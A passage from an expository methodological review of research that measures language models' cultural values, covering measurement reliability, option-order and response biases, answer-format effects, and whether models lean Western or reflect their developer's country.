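The last two designs cost the same. With one wording, even a million runs could not lift G above 1.0 / 2.5, or 0.40.

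If each model's noise had the same variance as the differences between models (a ratio of 1), and none of the noise were common to all models, G would be 0.50 for a single answer. With ten wordings and one run of each, G would be 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A question that is useless for comparing models after one answer may therefore be quite good after ten.

A researcher who compares a model with a country needs a stricter version, the dependability coefficient, which adds σ²_wording/w to the denominator. If σ²_wording in the example is 1.0, the coefficient is 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25 with one wording and one run, and 1.0 / 1.3 = 0.77 with ten wordings and one run of each.

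Anand found a ceiling of this sort in real data from tests in which one language model grades the answers of others, with the grader taking the place of the wording. Some graders favour some models, and adding more test questions cannot average that out if there is only one grader. On MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, Anand put the ceiling for one grader at 0.60 when the pool of possible graders included weak and outdated models, and at 0.80 when it included only current ones.

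Repeated runs can agree closely even when a different prompt or model would change the results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which three language models grade requests written by 120 learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree closely, at about 0.93, but the coefficient for a single grade is only 0.74 when other prompts and models are treated as equally acceptable.

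Kishore also warns that estimates based on three or four wordings are very imprecise, and recommends using six to ten that experts have checked for equivalence. Some studies of values already use that many wordings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave the models 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and pooled the results.

### Rankings across 224 scenarios

Averaging over more questions reduces noise, just as averaging over more wordings does, because a model may be unusually secular on one question and not on the next. The cultural map uses only ten questions, which can't average out much of this variation. Didenko and colleagues used far more, and their results are the best evidence of lasting differences between models.

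Each of their scenarios describes a situation and offers two reasonable courses of action. They combined seven themes (such as family, work and science), four roles and eight values to make 224 scenarios. Depending on the role, the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges what somebody else did. Half the scenarios belong to a sacred–secular axis and half to an obedient–emancipative one, where the emancipative option favours values such as autonomy, equality and having a say. A model's score is the share of secular or emancipative choices, from 0 to 1.

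The twenty models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian ones. Eleven of them also answered in Russian, and again at their developers' recommended temperature. Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately for each role, theme, language and temperature setting, and asked how well the rankings agreed.

They measured the agreement with Kendall's W. If m rankings cover n models, and R is the sum of the ranks that one model receives, then

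W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's R and the average R. (A small correction deals with ties.) If all the rankings are identical, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. Suppose one role ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W is 72 / 96, or 0.75.

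That value can look like closer agreement than it is, because m random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.50 for two rankings, 0.25 for four and 0.14 for seven. Didenko and colleagues therefore generated 20,000 sets of random rankings for each comparison.

| What changed | Rankings | Models | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Chance average | Level that 5% of random sets exceed |
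|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Theme | 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Agreement was significant at the 5% level in all eight cases and when the two axes were combined. The Friedman test, which is approximate, gives p-values just above 0.05 for language on the sacred–secular axis (p = 0.057) and on the combined scores (p = 0.052), but it has little power with only two rankings.

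Rankings can agree better than chance and still agree only weakly. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to interpret, and for m rankings it equals (mW − 1) / (m − 1). For roles it was 0.65 on the emancipative axis and 0.35 on the secular one. If we treat these correlations as rough reliabilities, the reliability of an average over k conditions is kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation. Averaging over all four roles therefore gives a reliability of 0.88 on the emancipative axis and 0.68 on the secular one. A model's overall score on the emancipative axis is then fairly dependable, but its score in any one role is much less so.

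The scores themselves varied widely with the model's role and the theme. Averaged over all models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of 0.22. Across themes, the share ranged from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family.

The rankings were stable mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. In the middle, several models moved 9 places or more between roles. On the sacred–secular axis, gpt-oss-120b moved 14 places, from 4th to 18th.

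Part of this reshuffling comes from the small number of scenarios. The models nearly always repeated their answers, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of scenarios, which is only 28 per axis in each role. A model that makes the emancipative choice 65% of the time would have a standard error of about 0.09 in one role, while the whole panel's overall scores span only 0.29. Some of this error cancels out in comparisons because the models answered the same scenarios, but models ranked next to each other in the middle of the table are still hard to separate.

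Different roles use different scenarios, which would change the models' rankings even if the roles themselves had no effect. Didenko and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings would agree in that case by swapping comparable scenarios between roles. The estimated average correlation was 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one, compared with the 0.65 and 0.35 they observed. So roles do reorder the models to some extent, partly because some models' scores change more across roles than others'. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 0.07 and GigaChat 2 Max's by 0.46.

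Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar values of W. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had nine models write in five contexts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and compared the emotions and personality traits in the texts. They concluded that rankings of models depend on the context. Their average W was 0.66, compared with a combined W of 0.69 for roles in Didenko and colleagues' study.

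The two results are compatible. On personality, the models that Trhlik and colleagues compared were never more than 1.6 percentage points apart, so a slight change could reverse their order. Didenko and colleagues' models were spread over 29 points. W depends on how much the models differ as well as on how steady they are, so researchers need the scores to interpret it.

### Could the stable ranking be a preference for the second option?

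Didenko and colleagues always showed the two options in the same order. They could tell from the vocabulary which option was secular or emancipative in 141 of their 225 items, and that option came second in 129 of the 141 (91.5%). A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role, theme and language, and at every temperature. Its rank would be stable but would not measure its values.

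*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented open models with pairs of answers to value dilemmas, showing each pair in both orders. Position had a significant effect in all 18 models with enough usable data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. The largest lean towards the first option was 16 percentage points from an even split, and the largest towards the second was 11 points.

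Suppose two models in Didenko and colleagues' panel had identical values but preferences as strong as these, differing by 0.27. The preference shifts a model's score in one direction for 91.5% of the scenarios and in the other for 8.5%, so the two models' scores would differ by about 0.27 × (0.915 − 0.085), or 0.22. The highest and lowest scores in the panel differed by 0.29.

This is close to a worst case. Most models in the STONIC study had weaker preferences, and all of them were open models, whereas Didenko and colleagues tested some of the strongest proprietary models of 2025. In another paired-choice test, Trhlik and colleagues found that about 80% of decisions stayed the same when they reversed the options, across five models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Didenko and colleagues also ran a pilot with both orders and saw no substantial effect, but they kept no record of its size or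 the models involved, so it is weak evidence that order didn't matter.

The large shifts between roles show that the models responded to content, since a model that chose only by position would have scored the same in every role. But the differences between models could still come from position. Two models could respond to the scenarios in the same way and have scores that differ by a constant amount because one chooses the second option more often.

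Showing every scenario in both orders would settle most of this but require twice as many queries. Didenko and colleagues plan to do so for some of the models. However, the option now shown second is also longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contains more hedging, so a model that favours longer or more cautious answers would still favour that option after the swap.

Didenko and colleagues also used a single prompt template, so their rankings can't be used to estimate the model-by-wording variance, which caused most of the error in the worked example. Scenarios may be less sensitive to wording than questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), changing the prompt moved models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% of their average, but their decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%. But Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, for 15 of the 25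 tests of ability, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts ranked the models in partly opposite orders. For now, Didenko and colleagues' results support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks the emancipative option more often than GPT-5 in this format, in this order and with this prompt.

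## Do a model's answers survive a change of wording, order or answer format?

Didenko and colleagues kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. Khan and colleagues had already varied the layout of their 180 opinion questions, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of an earlier generation. The four answers to a question such as "How important is religion in your life?" ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse. In a separate comparison, the model had to reply with either the number of its answer or the full text.

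Neither change affects what the question means, but all five models gave significantly different answers. Khan and colleagues found that the shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.333 apart after rescaling, so a model shifts by 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. A shift of that size could easily change which country the model is nearest to, although Khan and colleagues measured only the shift.

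There is a problem with their effect size. For two conditions with average ratings μ₁ and μ₂, they print it as

|w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the ratings in each condition. With equal groups, both shares are 0.5, so averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an effect of 0.1 although they are 0.2 apart. With unequal groups, the formula can produce an effect from nothing. If 300 ratings in one condition and 100 in the other all average 0.6, it gives |0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6| = 0.3.

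The formula may be a misprint, because Khan and colleagues describe the quantity in words as the absolute difference between the averages. This hardly matters for the opinion questions. Both layouts had the same number of questions and runs, so the printed formula would halve the reported shifts, and the comparison with 0.114 would understate how much the models' answers changed. It is harder to tell whether the formula matters for their second experiment.

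### Rating job applicants

The second experiment never asked the models about values. Khan and colleagues took 100 cover letters for technology jobs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, and GPT-4o rewrote every letter in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated the resulting 600 pairs. Khan and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt at a time:

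- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant
- whether it gave only a rating or also two or three sentences of reasons

The table shows the reported effects, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05. The columns for scale length and role contain standard deviations across three versions of the prompt, so they are not comparable with the other two columns.

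| Dimension | Compared or separate | Scale length | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

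Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Power distance was the steadiest dimension, and only the length of the scale moved it significantly. But a dimension can move without the effect being significant. Role moved power distance by 0.106 and scale length moved it by 0.046, yet only the effect of scale length was significant, so the tests of role were probably much less sensitive.

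Some of the largest numbers are hard to interpret. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the groups are equal in size, the printed formula cannot give more than 0.5, yet the reported effect of asking for reasons on long-term orientation is 0.770. Either the groups differed in size, or Khan and colleagues used a different formula or a longer scale. The role effects are also hard to interpret, because a standard deviation of 0.367 requires the highest and lowest of the three averages to be at least 0.73 apart, nearly three-quarters of a 0-to-1 scale.

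Two of the changes also altered more than the format. The hiring manager, unlike the other two roles, was described as working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A recruiter there might sensibly prefer an applicant who plans ahead or tolerates uncertainty, and these are two of the three dimensions that role affected. The prompt that asked for reasons told the model to give them before rating the letters, but then showed a reply format with the rating first.

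The changes to the scale are cleaner tests, and their effects were small (0.031 to 0.088). Including a middle option can matter more. GPT-4o valued lives in different countries unequally only when it could not choose "no preference". The reversed opinion questions remain Khan and colleagues' best evidence on the effect of changing the layout without changing the meaning.

### Preferring an option whatever the question

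Reversing the options can change a model's answers if the model tends to pick a particular label or place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey covering topics such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the labels A, B and so on, with the answers in different orders.

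Once every answer had appeared under every label, a model with no label preference would choose A as often as any other label. All the models departed substantially from this, most strongly those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The preference for A persisted when A was no longer first in the list, so it was at least partly a preference for the letter itself.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders, which cancels such preferences. Suppose a model's average answer on a four-point scale would be 3 if order had no effect, but it shifts half a point towards whichever answer is listed first. The average is 2.5 when 1 is listed first and 3.5 when 4 is listed first, so the mean is 3.

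After this correction, the models trained only to predict text gave nearly equal probability to every answer. For example, most Americans have not given birth in the past year, but such a model would give "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability. Models trained further as assistants varied more from question to question, but this training tended to bring the answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

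Near-random answers can make a model look as if it represents a particular group. If 55% of people in one country agree with a statement and 90% do in another, a model that answers at random is closer to the first country. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the census data and in other surveys, models seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. A study could report such a result as cultural alignment, and repeating the study would give the same result.

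A second kind of preference survives the averaging. A model may tend to agree with statements, or to disagree with them, wherever "agree" stands in the list. With their pairs of opposite statements, Meyer and colleagues could also estimate this response bias for each model separately. If m is the midpoint of the scale, t the respondent's trait and b the bias, the expected answers are

to a statement that expresses the trait: t + b

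to a statement that expresses its opposite: 2m − t + b

On a five-point scale with midpoint m = 3, an anxious person with t = 4 and no bias answers 4 to a statement that describes anxiety and 2 to one that describes the opposite. A model with average anxiety (t = 3) and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement gives them the same score. With both kinds, half the difference between the two answers is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and their average minus m is the bias.

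Bias accounted for most of the differences between models on the five scales of the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues also used 24 measures of attitudes to risk, made up of questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

Across all 29 measures, models appeared less consistent when the two kinds of item were more evenly balanced. The correlation was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reversed items, models reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists normally take as a sign of a good scale. On balanced measures, their answers were barely consistent, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. A high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire may therefore show only that a model is consistently biased.

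Some models tended to give high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree with the user can't explain the bias. Five open models gave the same number to every item on the personality questionnaire. Leaving them out lowered the correlations between the two kinds of statement only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.74.

On questionnaires about values, the effect of a response bias would depend on the scoring. Hofstede's individualism formula uses differences between pairs of answers, so a constant bias cancels out unless it pushes answers to the end of the scale. The bias does not cancel out in a score that adds up agreement with similarly worded statements.

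Newer models are less biased. Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including three versions of GPT-5.4. The models' average bias across the measures was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human. The typical proprietary model was no more biased than the typical person on two of the five personality traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The open models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not significantly less biased.

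### Reasons first, and more than one answer

Most studies ask the model for only a number, and many take only its most likely answer. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested both practices on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He compared asking for only a number with asking the model to justify its answer step by step first. He also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, with random sampling from the more probable words at a temperature of 0.7.

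The table gives each model's distance from American respondents when the questions were in English. This distance is the average squared difference between the model's answers and the American averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the distance is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, greedy | Reasons first, sampled |
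|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

The model closest to Americans is Qwen in the first column, Llama in the third and Mistral in the other two. Depending on the column, Mistral can be almost as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or much further from them than Iranians are.

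The nearest country also changes. In English, Qwen, a model from a Chinese company, was closest to China in one of the four set-ups and to the United Kingdom in the other three. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, was closest to China in the first set-up, to Iran in the second and fourth, and to the United States and the United Kingdom equally in the third. Some of these margins are tiny, but a researcher who used only one set-up could still have reported a nearest country.

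Sampling brought every model closer to the Americans than greedy decoding did. Part of this may be arithmetic, since greedy decoding gives a single whole-number answer, while the average of many samples can fall between whole numbers, as a country's average does. Libovický found that the distances stabilised only after about 100 samples. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

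The choice of distance measure also affects the results. Libovický calculated both the squared difference between average answers and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distributions of answers. When Llama gave only numbers, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced its distance from American answers on the first measure, from 0.098 to 0.073, but increased it on the second, from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all models, languages and countries, the two measures had a correlation of 0.465. The correlation was 0.276 for Llama alone and 0.832 for Mistral. The measures agreed more closely on rankings, with an overall rank correlation of 0.717.

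Both measures treat each question separately, although people's answers to different questions are related. For instance, those who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people in the survey and across conversations for the models, and measured the distance between the resulting tables. Americans' distance from the other five nationalities ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, while the models' distance from Americans in English ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. Mistral's best match on averages, the 0.022 in the table, had a distance of 1.62 on this measure, so it reproduced the average American answer but not the correlations between Americans' answers.

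These are small models, and the version of Mistral dates from 2023. Newer models seem less sensitive to reasoning. When Didenko and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of five models, including Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Medium 3.1, 90% to 97% of the choices stayed the same. But their scenarios offered only two options, which leaves less room for change than a ten-point scale. A preference for the second option could also have contributed to the agreement if it persisted with reasoning.

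### Letting the model answer freely

A researcher could avoid the problems that answer options cause by asking for free text instead. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared four formats: the survey's own options, the same options in reverse, free text with the instruction "take a clear stance", and free text with the instruction "feel free to express yourself". It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions that included the ten behind the cultural map. The prompt told the model to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o then matched each free-text reply to an option on the survey's scale. In a check of 200 replies, its choices agreed with the researchers' 95.7% of the time.

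Kabir and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that models match a culture better when they don't have to choose an option. The researchers score each answer both on whether it matches the country's answer exactly and on a softer measure that gives partial credit for coming close. Their English-language results, averaged over the five models and three countries, are as follows.

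| Format | Exact matches | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 43% | 66.8% |
| Reversed options | 35% | 66.3% |
| Free text, clear stance | 37% | 68.9% |
| Free text, express yourself | 40% | 70.3% |

The survey's own options produced the most exact matches, and free text did better only when close answers earned partial credit. A shift towards moderate answers would produce this pattern, because on a ten-point scale an answer of 5 or 6 always earns close to half the credit or more, even if it is rarely the exact answer. One of the two free-text formats had the best partial-credit score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but with four formats in total, chance alone would put a free-text format first in about half of them.

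The results from German prompts support the conclusion better. The average partial-credit score for Germany rose from 63.4% with the original options to 79.3% with the freest format, and four of the five models gained more than 9 points. The Bengali results are unusable as printed, because 15 of the 20 pairs of scores repeat the English ones, shifted by one column.

Reversing the order of the answer options changed the average partial-credit score by only half a point, but the score for a given model and country typically changed by 8 points, some up and some down. GPT-4's score for the United States fell from 73.9% to 49.4%. With ten questions and a temperature of 0.7, some of that movement is probably due to chance.

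Asking for free text also changes the question. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, whereas the free-text version asks for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable". The change is bigger for Hofstede's questions. When given answer options, the model says how important pleasant colleagues are to the man it is playing, but in free text it comments on whether they are of utmost importance "for the Germans", which tests what it knows about Germans.

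Whatever the format, researchers have to decide how to record replies that fit no option. Kabir and colleagues had no such replies in the closed formats. In free text, they had about 5% to 7% for Germany and the United States, which they marked as unclassifiable. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) instead recorded every unrecognisable reply as option 3, the middle of the scale, which makes a model that often fails to answer look moderate and stable.

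### People are inconsistent too

A defender of these studies can reply that survey respondents also react to order and wording, yet nobody concludes from this that people have no values. Khan and colleagues chose their prompt changes partly because survey researchers already knew that such changes affect people. For example, people may prefer one option when they see two together, but the other when they judge each separately.

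The reply somewhat weakens the case for Khan and colleagues' yardstick, because 0.114 measures how much countries differ, not how much people's answers would change if the options were reversed. If reversing them also moved people's answers by 0.12, the models would be no less consistent than the respondents in the original surveys.

Research on people suggests that the resemblance between their response biases and those of models is limited. Didenko and colleagues review research showing that people tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it, and report that some researchers think the effect has little practical importance in questionnaires. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that preferring the letter A, wherever it appears, differs from favouring whatever comes first. However, Libovický cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in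 which changes to the prompt produced biases like those of people.

People did better than models in two of the comparisons with human data. Meyer and colleagues gave models the same items that people had answered and found that most of the differences between people came from the traits the items measure. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models were less consistent than repeated random samples of World Values Survey respondents, particularly in languages other than English. Neither comparison measures the effect of reversing the answer options.

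A split-sample experiment would show whether the order of the options shifts people's answers as much as it shifts models' answers. In each of several countries, a random half of the respondents would see the options in one order and the other half in reverse, and the models would answer the same questions in both orders. Interviewers collect the World Values Survey's answers, but respondents in this experiment should read the questions on a screen, because order can have the opposite effect on people who are listening. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1,000 people in each half would give a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.013, for the shift on one question, which is small enough to distinguish a shift of 0.03 from one of 0.12.

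The experiment should also ask some people the same questions twice, once in each order, because it is unclear whether a model should be compared with a country or with a single person. A country's average answer can be stable even when its citizens answer inconsistently, because their inconsistencies partly cancel out. A model's preference for an option recurs in every run, so averaging over runs does not remove it.

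Whether the shift is the same for every country or model matters as well as its size. If reversing the options moved every country by 0.12 in the same direction, the gaps between countries would stay the same. The analysis should therefore test whether the order of the options changes the gaps between models more than it changes the gaps between countries. If it does, pointing out that people are also inconsistent doesn't defend comparisons between models. Otherwise, those comparisons are no more sensitive to option order than the cross-national surveys they draw on.

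## Do models lean Western, and does the developer's country matter?

Researchers have claimed that nearly all models answer like people in rich Western countries. They have also claimed that models' answers reflect the country of the company that built them, so Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than other models do. The more uniformly models lean Western, the less their answers can differ by the developer's country.

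### GPT models on the cultural map

The best-known evidence that models lean Western comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The paper, later extended to models from 2024, places five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map.

They first rebuilt the map from the answers 393,536 people gave to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart between 2005 and 2022. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions that best summarise how people differ, to reduce the map's ten questions to two axes. These axes capture 39% of the variation in the answers.

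They then asked each model the ten questions in English, at temperature zero. Each question followed one of ten short descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". GPT-3 answered under only one description because OpenAI withdrew the model before the other descriptions were ready.

To place an answer on the map, Tao and colleagues expressed it in standard deviations above or below the human average and applied the same weights as for people's answers. They rescaled the two totals, PC1 and PC2, to fit the published map:

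x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Here the x-axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the y-axis from traditional to secular values. Each model's position is a single point, averaged over the ten descriptions, and its distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points.

| Model | Nearest country | Distance | Distance from Jordan, the furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
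| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 |

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the secular axis, with no trend over time.

Tao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the English prompts and that ten wordings are not a comprehensive test. They also say that the answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations.

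The descriptions also make the result harder to interpret. If a model has learned the survey data and is told to answer as an average human being, its answers should be close to the world average, not to Finland's. The result could therefore mean that GPT models represent the average person inaccurately, not that they have Finnish values themselves.

The map also compares single respondents, the models, with national averages. In a later study, GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. No country's average reaches 10, because people disagree. A model can therefore lie further out than any country, and its nearest country is then the one furthest out in the same direction.

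### The 2026 replication

That later study is by Nguyen and Ahmad, whose noise-to-signal ratios cast doubt on how precise such positions are. They used the same ten questions and descriptions. Under the neutral instructions, ten of their twelve models answered enough questions to have a position.

| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
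| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten fell in the self-expression half. GPT-4o's position was 0.45 units from (3.35, 0.50), the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study. They describe this point once as the average of the GPT models and once as GPT-4o's own position. The general region replicates, since a shift of 0.45 is small compared with the 4.10 units between GPT-4o and Jordan. The nearest country might not replicate, because the shift is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland.

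Some of the agreement may be coincidence. Tao and colleagues standardised the models' answers against individual people's answers, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad describe standardising against country averages, which vary less. The same answers could therefore have different coordinates in the two studies.

The replication also supports only the self-expressive half of the usual description. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which every model landed in the self-expressive, secular quadrant, but four of the replication's ten models are on the traditional side.

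All ten models landed in the self-expression half of the map, but a model with no values might land there too. The chance of all ten doing so is 1 in 1,024 if each independently has an even chance of landing in either half, and a respondent with no values may not have an even chance. In most countries, most people say that others cannot be trusted, and trust counts towards self-expression. A program that answered at random would say half the time that people can be trusted, so it would look unusually self-expressive on that question. Yi-6B, which had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio of the twelve models, landed closer to the reference point than GPT-4o did. Placing a random answerer on the map would show how much of the lean can arise without any values.

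Results from other questionnaires are similar but less uniform. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire fifty times to each of eight models. They compared each model with six countries by adding up the differences between the model's scores and each country's published scores on the six dimensions. Five models were nearest to the United States, including DeepSeek V3.1 (a total difference of 52 points), GPT-5 (87) and Claude Opus 4 (114). However, two American models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, were nearest to Iran (68 and 89).

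These distances depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown chose the constants so that the midpoint of each dimension was 50. Different constants would move all the models by the same amount and could change which country is nearest. France was also the only European country in the comparison, so a model that resembled the Dutch or the Swedes could have appeared closest to the United States.

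Among newer models, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found an individualist lean in Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

### Training data, later training or the questionnaire?

The usual explanation for the Western lean is that models learn mostly from English text. If so, a model trained on more Chinese or Arabic text should give answers closer to those of people in China or the Arab countries. Nguyen and Ahmad treat the Qwen models and AceGPT as tests of this prediction.

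The three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were trained on a great deal of Chinese text, but all fell in the self-expression half. The two smallest were very secular, which would fit China, but the largest was slightly traditional. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, had no position because it refused to answer one question. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, purely as an illustration, AceGPT fell at about (0.5, 1.5). The nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was nearby.

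Neither test is strong. Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English, and all the questions were in English, which could have brought out what the models learned from English text. AceGPT's developers started from Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on overwhelmingly English text, and added Arabic text afterwards. AceGPT also refused to answer one of the ten questions, so its position depends on how the researcher handles the missing answer.

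Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean reflects the survey they used, which had ten questions in English, more than the models' training data. Their data cannot establish this, because every model answered the same survey in English. Testing it would require varying the questions and the language.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) did both in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the 36 statements of a moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered every question twenty times, in English for comparison with Americans and in Chinese for comparison with Chinese people.

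Haslett and colleagues rescaled every respondent's ratings to have the same average and spread. This removes a general preference for high or low numbers, which can distort other studies. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each person and each model, which is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

On the moral questionnaire, all twenty models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese. On the survey, so were all fifteen models that answered every question, and similarity to the models was 0.30 lower for Chinese people than for Americans. No single question explains this gap. Leaving out the most influential one, about homosexuality, reduced it by about a tenth. On the moral questionnaire, leaving out the statements about caring for others reduced the gap by about a third.

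However, the moral questionnaire separates the two nationalities poorly. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This gap was much larger for every model, so the questionnaire's weakness does not explain why the models lean away from Chinese answers, but it does make zero the wrong baseline for the gap.

Ten English questions therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the training data could be, and so could the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually train assistants to be harmless, and Haslett and colleagues point out that this could raise a model's ratings of statements about care, which Americans also rate highly and Chinese people rate only about average.

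Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo, but not GPT-3, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the training. But GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression, so that part of the lean doesn't seem to require this kind of training. The evidence is thin, because Tao and colleagues tested GPT-3 with only one wording and OpenAI had already trained that version on examples written by people.

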